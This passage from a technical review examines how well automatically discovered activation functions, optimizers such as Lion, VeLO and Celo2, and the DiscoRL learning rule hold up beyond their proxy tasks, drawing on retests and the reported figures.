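### Later searches

Other groups have continued to look for better activation functions. In *Efficient Activation Function Optimization through Surrogate Modeling*, Bingham and Miikkulainen trained three kinds of image network with each of 2,913 activation functions. They used the results to build a model that predicts a function's performance from measurements on the untrained network, then used that model to find new functions. *Evolving RL* describes a search in which a language model writes activation functions for particular reinforcement learning tasks. The resulting functions beat ReLU and tanh, but a function made for one task is not meant to transfer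 to others.

Prakash (2026), in *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures*, had an image network learn its activation function together with its weights, without a separate search. The function was a short sum of sine and cosine waves with five learned coefficients. A new network of the same design, with those coefficients frozen, reached 63.9% on ImageNet, compared with 62.5% with GELU.

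The frozen function also ranked first among eleven in 15 of 16 tests, which paired each of four other architectures with each of four datasets. When Prakash tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each function, the 15 wins fell to 11, so some of its apparent advantage had come from settings that suited it better than its rivals. The networks were tiny, with about 3 million weights in the ImageNet test and 100,000 in the others, so it is unknown whether the gain would hold in a large model.

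### AlphaEvolve and extrapolation

In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (February 2026), Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for activation functions that help a network handle inputs unlike its training data. The system could write any Python function whose output has the same size as its input, up to a limit on the amount of arithmetic, rather than combining parts from a preset list. The researchers started the search from ReLU alone and prompted the language model to improve scores on unfamiliar data and justify each proposal mathematically. To score a function, the system put it into a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, trained the network for 50 steps on a synthetic problem and measured its squared error on inputs outside the training range, with lower error giving higher fitness.

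In the synthetic problems, the network had to reproduce random polynomials, products of sine waves, spherical harmonics (wave patterns on a sphere) or 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Training inputs might lie between 0 and 0.5 and test inputs between 0.5 and 1, so a network had to extrapolate well to score well. Each run used one kind of problem.

A typical run began by rediscovering known functions such as Swish. This is less informative than the rediscovery in 2017, because the language model had very probably read about Swish. The run then combined known functions in new ways. Two of the results add a wave to GELU, which is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x:

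GELUSine(x) = GELU(x) + 0.1 · sin x

GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) · (1 + 0.5 · sin(πx)/(πx))

The wave in GELUSine continues indefinitely. In GELU-Sinc, it raises the output by up to half near zero and fades as x moves away from zero, leaving plain GELU. Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that a periodic part lets a network store a pattern from its training range and repeat it outside that range. ReLU and GELU can fit a wave within the training range but can't continue it beyond.

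They then trained larger networks with the new functions on four standard tasks. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test ordinary image classification. In CLRS-30, a network learns to imitate algorithms such as quicksort on inputs of length up to 16 and is then tested on inputs of length 64. In ogbg-molhiv, a network predicts whether a molecule blocks HIV replication, and the test molecules have different core structures from those in training. The ogbg-molhiv score is the probability that the network ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one.

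| Function | Error on synthetic tests (× 10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CLRS-30 | ogbg-molhiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 94.7% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 0.756 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 94.8% | 74.5% | 87.4% | 0.758 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 94.6% | 74.5% | 86.7% | 0.765 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 94.8% | 73.9% | 88.7% | 0.776 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 88.6% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 0.755 |

GELU-Sinc beat ReLU on all four tasks. Against GELU, a stronger baseline, it gained 1.3 points on CLRS-30 and 0.018 on ogbg-molhiv, tied on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.6 points on ImageNet. The gains came on the two tasks with a shift between training and test data, which the search had selected for. They are small, and the published scores have no error bars. Vitvitskyi and colleagues singled out GELU-Sinc after comparing nine finalists on these same tasks, so some of its lead may be luck. GELUSine improved on GELU only on ogbg-molhiv.

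### Why the best score did not transfer

The Turbulent function had less than half of GELU's error on the synthetic tests and came last on all four standard tasks, 12.5 points behind ReLU on ImageNet. Its formula is

f(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|/2) + 0.2 · exp(−z²/2) · sin(2x), with z = (x − mean)/sd

where the mean and standard deviation (sd) cover all the values that reach the layer in the current batch. The output for one example therefore depends on which other examples share its batch. GELUSine and GELU-Sinc are pointwise, meaning that each output depends on a single input value.

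Vitvitskyi and colleagues explain the failure as overfitting to the statistics of the synthetic data. This is plausible because training and test inputs came from separate ranges, so the mean and spread of a batch could show which range it came from, and the function could adjust. But an ImageNet batch mixes unrelated pictures, so its mean gives little information about any one of them.

The other half of the formula may also contribute to the problem. The slope of ln(1 + x/2) is 0.5 at zero and only 0.08 at x = 10, so gradients can shrink from layer to layer. This would matter less in a network with three hidden layers than in the 50-layer network they used for ImageNet. Testing the function without its batch term would separate the two explanations, but they do not report doing so.

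They give the same explanation for four more elaborate functions, which scored extremely well on the synthetic problems but did badly on images or ran out of memory. The code in their appendix doesn't support it. Two of the four, Quaternion-Inspired and Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion, are pointwise. The other two mix values from different units within one example, not across the batch. All four are long programs with many constants, which gave the search many ways to fit the synthetic problems. A rule that allowed only pointwise functions would have excluded Turbulent but not Quaternion-Inspired or Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion.

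Scoring on unfamiliar inputs did not prevent the overfitting. The inputs were new to each small network, but every round used the same kind of test, so the search could adapt its functions to that test. A different second proxy task, such as training a small image classifier, might have exposed the problem during the search. In 2019, Eger and colleagues had found that most of the functions from the 2017 search did poorly on language tasks, and had recommended that searches for activation functions use several tasks.

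## Did Lion and other discovered optimizers hold up?

Lion is the best-known optimizer found by automated search. It beat AdamW on many image models, but the two performed roughly equally in careful retests on language models. Lion also saves memory on any model, because the saving follows from its formula.

### PowerSign and AddSign

In 2017 Irwan Bello, Barret Zoph, Vijay Vasudevan and Quoc Le used a reinforcement learning controller to search for optimizers. They published two of the results, PowerSign and AddSign, which take larger steps when the current gradient and its running average have the same sign.

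Chen and colleagues, a group that also included Le, later retested both on two vision Transformers, which are Transformers that classify images. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every optimizer. On ImageNet, PowerSign and AddSign finished 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points below AdamW. Chen and colleagues think that such searches were too restricted. The controller could combine fixed ingredients, such as the gradient and its running average, but it could not change how the average itself worked. (Other researchers have trained neural networks to act as optimizers. VeLO, the largest such effort, belongs to the next section.)

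### The search for Lion

Each candidate in the search for Lion was a short program. It took the weights, gradients, learning rate and two stored variables, and returned an update and new values for the stored variables. AdamW fits this format, with its two running averages as the stored variables, so no candidate could need more memory than AdamW. Each line of a program applied one of about 45 mathematical functions, such as a square root or a weighted average, to constants or earlier results.

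The search used the evolutionary cycle described in the first section, starting from 1,000 copies of AdamW. Each change inserted a line, deleted a line or altered one of a line's inputs. If a changed program carried out the same calculation as an earlier one, the search reused the earlier score. Otherwise, it trained a small model to score the program.

One run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. About 89% repeated earlier calculations, so the run had to train models to test only 20,000 to 30,000. Chen and colleagues did five runs starting from AdamW, then another round starting from the best program found so far. In total, the search took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on one TPU V2 chip.

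A search that could change only AdamW's constants ended well behind the full search, even with four times the compute. The gain on the proxy tasks therefore came from new update rules and not just from better tuning of the old one.

The search used tiny proxy models. The image model was a vision Transformer with three layers of 96 units, trained on a tenth of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. The language model was a two-layer Transformer that processed 32 tokens at a time. Both trained on batches of 64 examples.

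### Meta-overfitting and funnel selection

Chen and colleagues tested programs from the search on larger tasks that did not count towards fitness. Performance on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy at first improved along with fitness. Later it fell while fitness kept rising, which is called meta-overfitting. The decline began about 15% of the way through the search in one run and about 90% of the way through in another.

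Across 50 runs, half began to meta-overfit early, while a few did so much later. The later a run began to meta-overfit, the better its best program did on the larger task. This link is partly automatic, since a run that keeps improving for longer has more time to reach a high peak. The fitness curve doesn't show when performance on the larger task starts to decline, so a team has to run larger tests to know which programs to keep. It also helps to have several independent runs to choose from.

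Chen and colleagues used funnel selection to choose among the programs with high fitness. They first tested these programs on a task 10 times larger than the proxy, with a larger model and longer training. Only programs that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger, which saved compute by eliminating most weak candidates at the smaller size. This reduced the gap between the proxy and the target tasks, but the largest target tasks were still at least 100 times larger than the last test. They also chose Lion partly for its simplicity and low memory use.

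### What people changed by hand

The winning program had 21 lines. After an automatic check had removed the lines with no effect, about a dozen remained, and people simplified those. They deleted an arcsine and a step that limited the size of the gradient, because quality did not drop without them. Three other lines squared a variable m, took the square root and divided m by the result, which is a roundabout way of finding the sign of m:

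m / √(m²) = sign(m)

In effect, the search had replaced AdamW's v, the average of squared gradients, with m².

The search found the form of the rule, but people also merged two of its averaging steps into one and chose how far back the average reaches. The program's constants for these steps were about 0.9 and 1.109, and their product, 0.998, is the fraction of the old average kept at each step. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99 and shortens the average's memory from more than 500 steps to about 100. They used 0.98 for language models, and Wen and colleagues later settled on 0.95 for their smallest model.

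### One step of Lion and AdamW

Lion stores one running average, m, for each weight w. Given the gradient g, it computes

c = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

w_new = w − η · (sign(c) + λ · w)

m_new = β₂ · m + (1 − β₂) · g

where β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. AdamW computes

m_new = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v_new = β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

w_new = w − η · (m_new / (√v_new + ε) + λ · w)

where β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.999. (AdamW also applies a correction that matters only early in training.)

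Suppose that w = 0.5, m = 0.02 and g = −0.3, and that AdamW's v is 0.01. Suppose also that Lion uses η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, while AdamW uses η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1.

| Quantity | Lion | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of old average and new gradient | 0.018 − 0.030 = −0.012 | 0.018 − 0.030 = −0.012 |
| Direction and size of the step | sign(−0.012) = −1 | −0.012 / 0.1004 = −0.12 |
| New weight | 0.5 − 0.0001 · (−1 + 0.5) = 0.50005 | 0.5 − 0.001 · (−0.12 + 0.05) = 0.50007 |
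| New stored average m | 0.0198 − 0.0030 = 0.0168 | −0.012 |

Apart from weight decay, AdamW moves the weight by only 12% of its learning rate, because recent gradients have partly cancelled out. Lion uses only the sign of c, so it always moves the weight by its full learning rate and needs a smaller learning rate than AdamW. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues set Lion's learning rate three to ten times lower than AdamW's and its weight decay correspondingly higher.

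The example also shows why Lion has two averaging constants. A single large gradient reversed the direction of the step, but the stored average stayed positive. With two constants, the latest gradient can change the step while the stored average still reflects many earlier ones. Chen and colleagues tested versions with a single constant on a vision Transformer. These reached 79.5% and 79.9% on ImageNet, compared with 80.8% for Lion and 80.1% for AdamW.

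An optimizer from 1993 and signSGD in 2018 had already used the sign alone. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also found a sign-based rule, combined with parts of Adam, AdamW's predecessor. This is some further evidence that signs are useful, but the search scored its candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and its optimizer's short memory may suit only short training.

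### The original results

Chen and colleagues made their largest claim for Lion using vision Transformers trained on JFT, Google's private collection of labelled images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They estimated that Lion needed up to five times less compute than AdamW to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet ReaL, a version of the test with corrected labels. On the ordinary ImageNet test, it needed about three times less.

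The difference looks smaller in accuracy than in these ratios. With the same network and length of training, Lion's accuracy on ImageNet was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points higher than AdamW's. Accuracy rises slowly with compute at this level, so a lead of that size was enough for one network trained with Lion to match a network twice as large trained with AdamW.

The table shows some of the other results. The baseline is AdamW, except in the last two rows, where it is Adafactor, a related optimizer that uses less memory.

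| Test | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, a vision Transformer, on ImageNet | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| The same with strong augmentation | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, an older type of image network, on ImageNet | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| Image generation at 256 by 256 pixels (FID, lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| BASIC-L, a model trained on images and captions, on ImageNet without fine-tuning | 85.7% | 88.3% |
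| Language model with 7.5 billion weights, average of 21 language understanding tests | 61.3 | 61.7 |

The image generator in the fourth row is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. Lion reached AdamW's final quality on this model in 2.3 times fewer training steps.

Chen and colleagues reported several cases where Lion had little or no benefit. The gain was small on ResNets and shrank under strong augmentation (random alterations of the training images). They expected no gain at batch sizes below 64. Lion also did about as well as the baseline on one text-to-image model, in training language models to fill in missing words, and in training language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on a very large text collection. In the last case, Lion's average scores on language tests were slightly higher than Adafactor's, but the two had the same perplexity throughout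 training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and Chen and colleagues consider it arguably more reliable than the test scores.

Many of these limits would make sense if Lion helps by reducing overfitting. ViT-B/16 ended with a higher training loss under Lion than under AdamW (0.75 against 0.61), yet it was 2 points more accurate on new images. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking signs adds noise to the updates, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. Strong augmentation and very large datasets also prevent overfitting, so Lion would help less when they are used.

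The image proxy went through its training images about 15 times, which may have favored this kind of optimizer. Chen and colleagues found that proxies with less data tended to produce optimizers better at preventing overfitting. Lion's speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on two smaller text collections also fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues left the largest model out of the comparison on one of those collections because it overfitted so severely.

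Lion's advantage also depends on batch size. On ViT-B/16, AdamW did best with batches of 256 images and Lion with batches of 4,096. With batches of 32,000, Lion led by 2.5 points. The search could not have selected Lion for its strength at large batch sizes, because the proxy tasks used batches of 64. In this respect, Lion did better outside the proxy than on it. But most of the ImageNet comparisons used batches of 4,096, which favored Lion, and the gap would have been smaller if each optimizer had used its best size.

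### Retests on language models

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer the same way. They started from the published settings, tried other values for one hyperparameter at a time and kept a change if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, repeating this until no change helped. They did a full search for six combinations of model size and amount of text, then retuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters for six more. The amount of text ranged from one to eight times the common "Chinchilla" guideline of about 20 tokens per weight.

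To measure speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses at each model size:

loss = α · D^(−B) + β

where D is the number of training tokens and α, B and β are fitted constants. The curve shows how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival's loss.

Optimizers that treat each weight separately, such as AdamW and Lion, averaged less than 1.2 times AdamW's speed. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster. The table gives final losses for the shortest and longest runs at each size, with Muon, a human-designed optimizer, for comparison.

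| Weights | Training tokens | AdamW | Lion | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2 billion | 3.529 | 3.552 | 3.464 |
| 130 million | 21 billion | 3.262 | 3.252 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 3.264 | 3.268 | 3.224 |
| 300 million | 48 billion | 3.043 | 3.046 | 3.032 |
| 520 million | 10 billion | 3.110 | 3.108 | 3.073 |
| 520 million | 85 billion | 2.913 | 2.915 | 2.900 |

Across the twelve combinations, Lion had a lower loss than AdamW in two, the same loss in one and a higher loss in nine. The difference was 0.007 or less in nine of the twelve, and Wen and colleagues treated two settings as equally good if their losses differed by about that much or less. The losses are too close to show a clear trend with model size, although Wen and colleagues report that Lion's disadvantage grew as models got larger. They did not test Lion on models with more than 520 million weights.

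In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights and found that Lion's rank among the optimizers changed with batch size.

| Weights | Tokens per batch | Lion compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 16,000 | Worse |
| 124 million | 131,000 | Better in short runs, worse in long ones |
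| 124 million | 262,000 | At least as good, even in a long run |
| 720 million | 1 million | Worse |

Small batches hurt Lion because its sign function discards the size of the update and keeps only the direction. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 1 and the noise in one batch has a standard deviation of 4. The measured gradient has the right sign only 60% of the time. A batch 16 times larger reduces the standard deviation to 1, and the sign is right 84% of the time. Lion's running average smooths out some of this noise, but Lion still takes a full step when the sign is barely better than chance, whereas AdamW takes a smaller one.

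Lion also did better with a longer warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. With 131,000 tokens per batch, extending the warmup from the usual 2,000 steps to 8,000 let Lion overtake AdamW in the long run.

The poor result at 720 million weights may mean that Lion's advantage disappears in larger models, or that Lion needed more tuning. Semenov and colleagues found that sign-based optimizers needed a new learning rate as models grew, and they had to halve Lion's between 124 and 210 million weights. They also tuned less thoroughly at the largest size, relying partly on what had worked in smaller models. Wen and colleagues think that some of the learning rates there were too low. Even so, none of the larger tests gives reason to expect an advantage in loss, including those of models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights in the original study.

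Lion can be worth using even when it reaches the same loss as AdamW. In the original study, one vision Transformer needed 16 TPU V4 chips with AdamW and 8 with Lion. Lion's simpler arithmetic also made each training step 2% to 15% faster. Wen and colleagues found that Lion needed at most 5% more tokens than AdamW. If the speedup holds for their models, then where Lion needs at least as many tokens as AdamW, its total training time would be between 3% longer and 13% shorter.

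### How weak baselines inflate gains

The first section mentioned that a badly chosen learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe inflated speedups. Wen and colleagues also found other causes.

Comparing optimizers with shared hyperparameters is unfair because their best values can differ. AdamW did best with a weight decay of about 0.1 and Lion with about 0.6. On the smallest model, giving Lion AdamW's value raised its loss from 3.549 to 3.562. Unequal settings can instead favor Lion. In short runs by Semenov and colleagues, Lion with a weight decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with 0.1. But AdamW also improved when its weight decay rose to 0.5, so part of Lion's apparent lead came from the setting.

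Some optimizer comparisons stop too early. Most training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as it falls, so the optimizer that leads halfway through may finish behind. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs.

A carefully tuned baseline can still mislead if the training setup is flawed. The developers of Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speedup, tuned AdamW's learning rate properly. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with fully shuffled text. With full shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models with fewer than 500 million weights. By contrast, the developers of another optimizer, SOAP, tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to what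 Wen and colleagues measured.

### Muon and Hyperball

Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024. It works on a whole matrix of weights at once. A singular value decomposition splits the running average of the gradient, M, into three factors:

M = U · Σ · Vᵀ

U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon replaces M with U · Vᵀ, which sets every strength to 1, and uses the result as its step. Lion similarly sets the size of each individual number to 1 and keeps its sign. Computing an exact decomposition would be slow, so Muon approximates U · Vᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW still updates some parts of the model, such as the output layer.

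Muon had a lower loss than AdamW in all twelve combinations that Wen and colleagues tested up to 520 million weights, but its speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They then fitted curves to both optimizers' losses and predicted that AdamW would have a slightly lower loss at 7 billion weights with the Chinchilla amount of text. The predicted gap is only about 0.002, which is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits (0.003 and 0.005), so the prediction is effectively a tie.

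*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) argues that weight decay caused much of this decline. Modern Transformers contain normalization layers, so multiplying a weight matrix by a constant has little effect on the model's output compared with changing the matrix's direction. A step of a given length turns a matrix with small weights further than one with large weights, so weight decay indirectly controls the speed of learning by limiting the size of the weights.

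Their method, Hyperball, controls it directly by fixing the size of the weights and of the step:

W_new = R · N(W − η · R · N(u))

Here u is the step that Muon or another optimizer computes. N divides a matrix by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and R is the norm of the weight matrix at the start of training. With Hyperball, Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on a model with 1.2 billion weights, compared with about 1.1 times for plain Muon, and its lead grew with longer training.

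At 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball finished training with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. The gap is large compared with those in the table above, but Wen, Dang and colleagues chose both runs' hyperparameters by hand, so unequal tuning may explain part of it.

These comparisons also change both the optimizer and the use of Hyperball, because the AdamW baseline does not use Hyperball. On a public benchmark that counts training steps to a fixed loss, Hyperball cut Adam's steps from 5,625 to 4,875 and lowered its final loss, while Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without it. Adam with Hyperball would therefore be a stricter baseline for measuring Muon's lead in large models. Still, the results suggest that a gain can shrink with model size because of a setting used alongside the discovery, and that developers may be able to recover the lost gain.

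Most of these figures compare optimizers by tokens, and the ranking can change when they are compared by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two small image classifiers. They tried 23 candidate settings per task for each optimizer, then trained with the chosen setting from five random starting points. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But Muon's own calculations took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW's. At equal training time, Muon stayed ahead on images, but AdamW was 3% to 7% better on language.

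Akhtar and colleagues used a basic implementation of Muon on models with at most 34 million weights, and they warn against applying their timing results to large models trained with faster code. Lion has no comparable problem at any model size, because computing a sign takes almost no time.

### Later theory and production use

The search produced Lion without any theory of why it works. Theorists have since interpreted it as a method for constrained optimization, meaning that it minimizes the loss while keeping every weight within fixed limits:

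minimize the loss subject to |w| ≤ 1/λ for every weight

The limits follow from the update rule. The sign term moves a weight by η, and weight decay moves it towards zero by η · λ · |w|. When |w| exceeds 1/λ, the decay is larger than the sign term, so the weight shrinks. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight outwards, the weight settles at the limit, where the two terms cancel. A weight inside the limits can settle only where its gradient is zero on average. These are the conditions for a minimum of the constrained problem.

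How much the limits matter depends on the settings. For ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation, Chen and colleagues used λ = 10, which limits weights to between −0.1 and 0.1. For the language model with 7.5 billion weights, they used λ = 0.01, so the limit was 100. That model trained for about 100,000 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.0001, so the sign term could move a weight by at most 10 in total. The limit could hardly have affected that model, so the theory doesn't by itself explain how well Lion trains large language models.

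Google has used Lion in the production system that predicts whether people will click on its search ads. Chen and colleagues mention this but don't say how much Lion improved the system.

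## Do learned optimizers and reinforcement learning rules work on unfamiliar tasks?

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that replaces a hand-designed update formula such as AdamW's. The largest one, VeLO, did well on small tasks but failed on large models. Newer learned optimizers take a tiny fraction of the compute to train and work on language models with over a billion weights, though the best hand-designed optimizer still beats them at that size. A reinforcement learning rule from 2025, also a neural network, does well in games that weren't used to discover it, but independent tests of it have been small.

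### Meta-training

Meta-training finds the optimizer's own weights with two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training, except that the learned optimizer computes each step:

w_new = w − U(g, s; θ)

Here U is the learned optimizer, θ its weights, g the gradient of the model's loss, and s other information such as running averages of past gradients. U usually applies the same calculation to every weight w, so it can train a model of any size. After N steps, the model's loss L(θ) indicates how good the optimizer is. The outer loop changes θ to lower that loss, and the inner loop starts again, often on a different task.

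To improve θ, the outer loop needs the gradient of L. Computing it exactly is rarely useful, because a tiny change in θ can have a huge effect after thousands of steps. Many teams estimate a smoothed version by trial instead:

gradient of L ≈ (1/(2σ²P)) · Σᵢ εᵢ · (L(θ + εᵢ) − L(θ − εᵢ))

Each εᵢ is a random change to θ with standard deviation σ, and P is the number of changes tried. If adding εᵢ gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the outer loop moves θ in the direction of −εᵢ. Computing each L in the sum requires a training run, so the inner tasks (the proxy tasks here) have to be small.

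### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to make a learned optimizer generalize by meta-training it at large scale on varied tasks. Their program assembled tasks at random from different model types, datasets, loss functions, layer sizes and activation functions. The models included image networks, Transformers, recurrent networks and other learned optimizers. The program also altered tasks, for example by changing the numerical precision, and favored tasks that ran quickly. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months.

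VeLO consists of two networks. The larger one takes summary statistics for each weight matrix, the loss and the fraction of training completed as input, and outputs the weights of a tiny network. This tiny network has two layers of four units and computes the update for each weight. The user doesn't set a learning rate and only has to specify how many steps the training will take.

VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. On over 85% of the tasks, one run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings for NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. These tasks were new but similar to those in meta-training, and the comparison used training loss. VeLO also matched or beat the best of 20 Adam settings on five of six larger tasks from an early version of AlgoPerf.

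Metz and colleagues also looked for failures and found several:

- Above about 500 million weights, VeLO fell behind tuned baselines. Training was unstable on a language model with 8 billion weights, and an untuned optimizer did better in the same number of steps with batches a quarter of the size. Only a few meta-training tasks had models even 5% as large as 500 million weights.
- VeLO's performance declined as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. On one task about the properties of materials, it was far better than a tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but from 200,000 steps its own results got worse.
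- In reinforcement learning, which was absent from meta-training, VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk much less well than Adam did. With a second training method, the robot only stood still.

### The retest of VeLO

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers on four AlgoPerf tasks. The hand-designed optimizers ran at their default settings, which should have favored VeLO. The table gives the losses of VeLO and Adam after the same number of steps.

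| Task | Training loss, VeLO | Training loss, Adam | Validation loss, VeLO | Validation loss, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on ads | 0.1229 | 0.1225 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.2804 | 0.2702 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 1.5017 | 1.9438 |
| Predicting molecular properties | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0515 |

Untuned Adam reached a lower training loss than VeLO on three of the four tasks, even though Metz and colleagues had meta-trained VeLO to minimize training loss. Rezk and colleagues suggest that these tasks resembled VeLO's meta-training tasks less than the 83 small tasks did, and that the original comparison on AlgoPerf included too few other optimizers.

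They also showed that the number of steps given to VeLO is a hyperparameter in practice. When they gave it 75% of the true number, it reached the training target on the advertising task in time but missed it on the molecule task. With the full number, the results were reversed.

In the retest, VeLO did better on speed than the paper's conclusions suggest. Rezk and colleagues scored each optimizer from 0 to 1 by how quickly it reached set targets. For training targets, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. But for validation targets, measured in elapsed time, VeLO scored 0.71, while the best of its five rivals scored 0.49. They attribute this to overfitting. VeLO lowered the training loss more slowly, which helped in the same way as stopping a run early. The advantage is still useful to someone who wants accuracy on new data, but four tasks are too few to expect it in general.

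### Learned optimizers from a few GPU-hours

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) later used far less compute, training the optimizer Celo in 24 GPU-hours on a small, fixed set of tasks that they varied artificially. They divided a model's stored weights by a random number τ, then multiplied them by τ before use. This leaves the model's initial output unchanged, but the optimizer receives weights 1/τ times as large and gradients τ times as large, so one task can stand in for many. Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of unseen tasks. However, its learned schedule of step sizes did not carry over to large models.

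Its successor leaves the learning rate to the user. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, meta-trained a network for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, each of which was to classify 8-by-8-pixel images. They divide its output Δ by the root mean square of the numbers in Δ:

w_new = w − η · Δ/rms(Δ)

Weight decay is left out here. The network now determines only the direction of the step and the relative sizes of its parts, so it can't make the whole step too large on an unfamiliar task.

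Celo2 beat both VeLO and AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the models in its meta-training. In a vision Transformer run 25 times longer than any in its meta-training, it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. It also matched tuned AdamW on Atari games, where VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

It is less clear how much of this success comes from the learned part, because Celo2 also borrows Muon's step of setting all the strengths in a matrix to 1 and uses AdamW for some weights. In one comparison on a language model with 124 million weights, Celo2 applied Muon's step to its network's output, Muon applied it to an average of past gradients, and everything else was the same. Their final losses were effectively tied, at 3.3559 and 3.3564. A version of Celo2 without the borrowed parts also trained that model stably, though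 less well.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) changes meta-training by resuming many inner runs from a late point in an earlier run instead of starting afresh, so the optimizer gets more training on the stages where errors build up. Early in meta-training, the optimizer also imitates a hand-designed one, which keeps meta-training stable. With less than 7 GPU-hours of meta-training, their version of Celo2 beat tuned AdamW on every task. It also beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million weights, but lost to Muon at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues say that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. Eugene Belilovsky is a co-author of all three studies, so this is not an independent replication of Celo2.

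Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, trained a network to choose how much weight an optimizer gives to averages of the gradient over different past periods. Meta-training took only 0.87 GPU-hours and used runs of 160 steps on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each. They then used the optimizer for up to 100,000 steps. It had a lower final validation loss than Adam on two small language models (3.463 against 3.810, and 4.250 against 4.268) and also beat Adam on a vision Transformer and nine graph networks.

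But Choi and colleagues did not tune Adam, and in the learned optimizer's runs, Adam still trained the input and output layers of both language models. When the learned optimizer trained every layer of the second language model, each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam, so its lead of 0.018 would probably disappear at equal training time.

### A discovered reinforcement learning rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. People normally write the rule that turns this experience into a loss for the agent's network. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) explored learning such rules from data. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did so on a much larger scale at Google DeepMind and published the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

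The rule is a "meta-network" that takes as input the agent's rewards, predictions and policy (the probabilities it gives to each action). Some predictions have a fixed meaning, such as the value of an action, while others have none at the start. The meta-network's output defines the loss for both the policy and the predictions, so it determines what the agent learns to predict as well as how it learns to act. Some of the predictions with no initial meaning came to forecast large rewards.

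To discover the learning rule, Oh and colleagues trained hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. An outer loop estimated which changes to the meta-network would improve the agents' performance and adjusted it in that direction. The first version, Disco57, was meta-trained on 57 Atari games. They then tested it without further meta-training on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds.

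Oh and colleagues next added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the discovery environments to produce Disco103, so those two benchmarks were held-out tests only for Disco57. They then tested both versions on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), none of which had been used in discovery. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including in environments with very different observations and actions. It also worked for agents with far more weights and data than those in discovery.

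The rule improved as the environments became more numerous, varied and difficult, and as the total amount of experience increased. Disco57 and Disco103 differ in both the number and the kinds of environments used, so comparing them isn't enough to show which mattered more.

### Outside tests of Disco103

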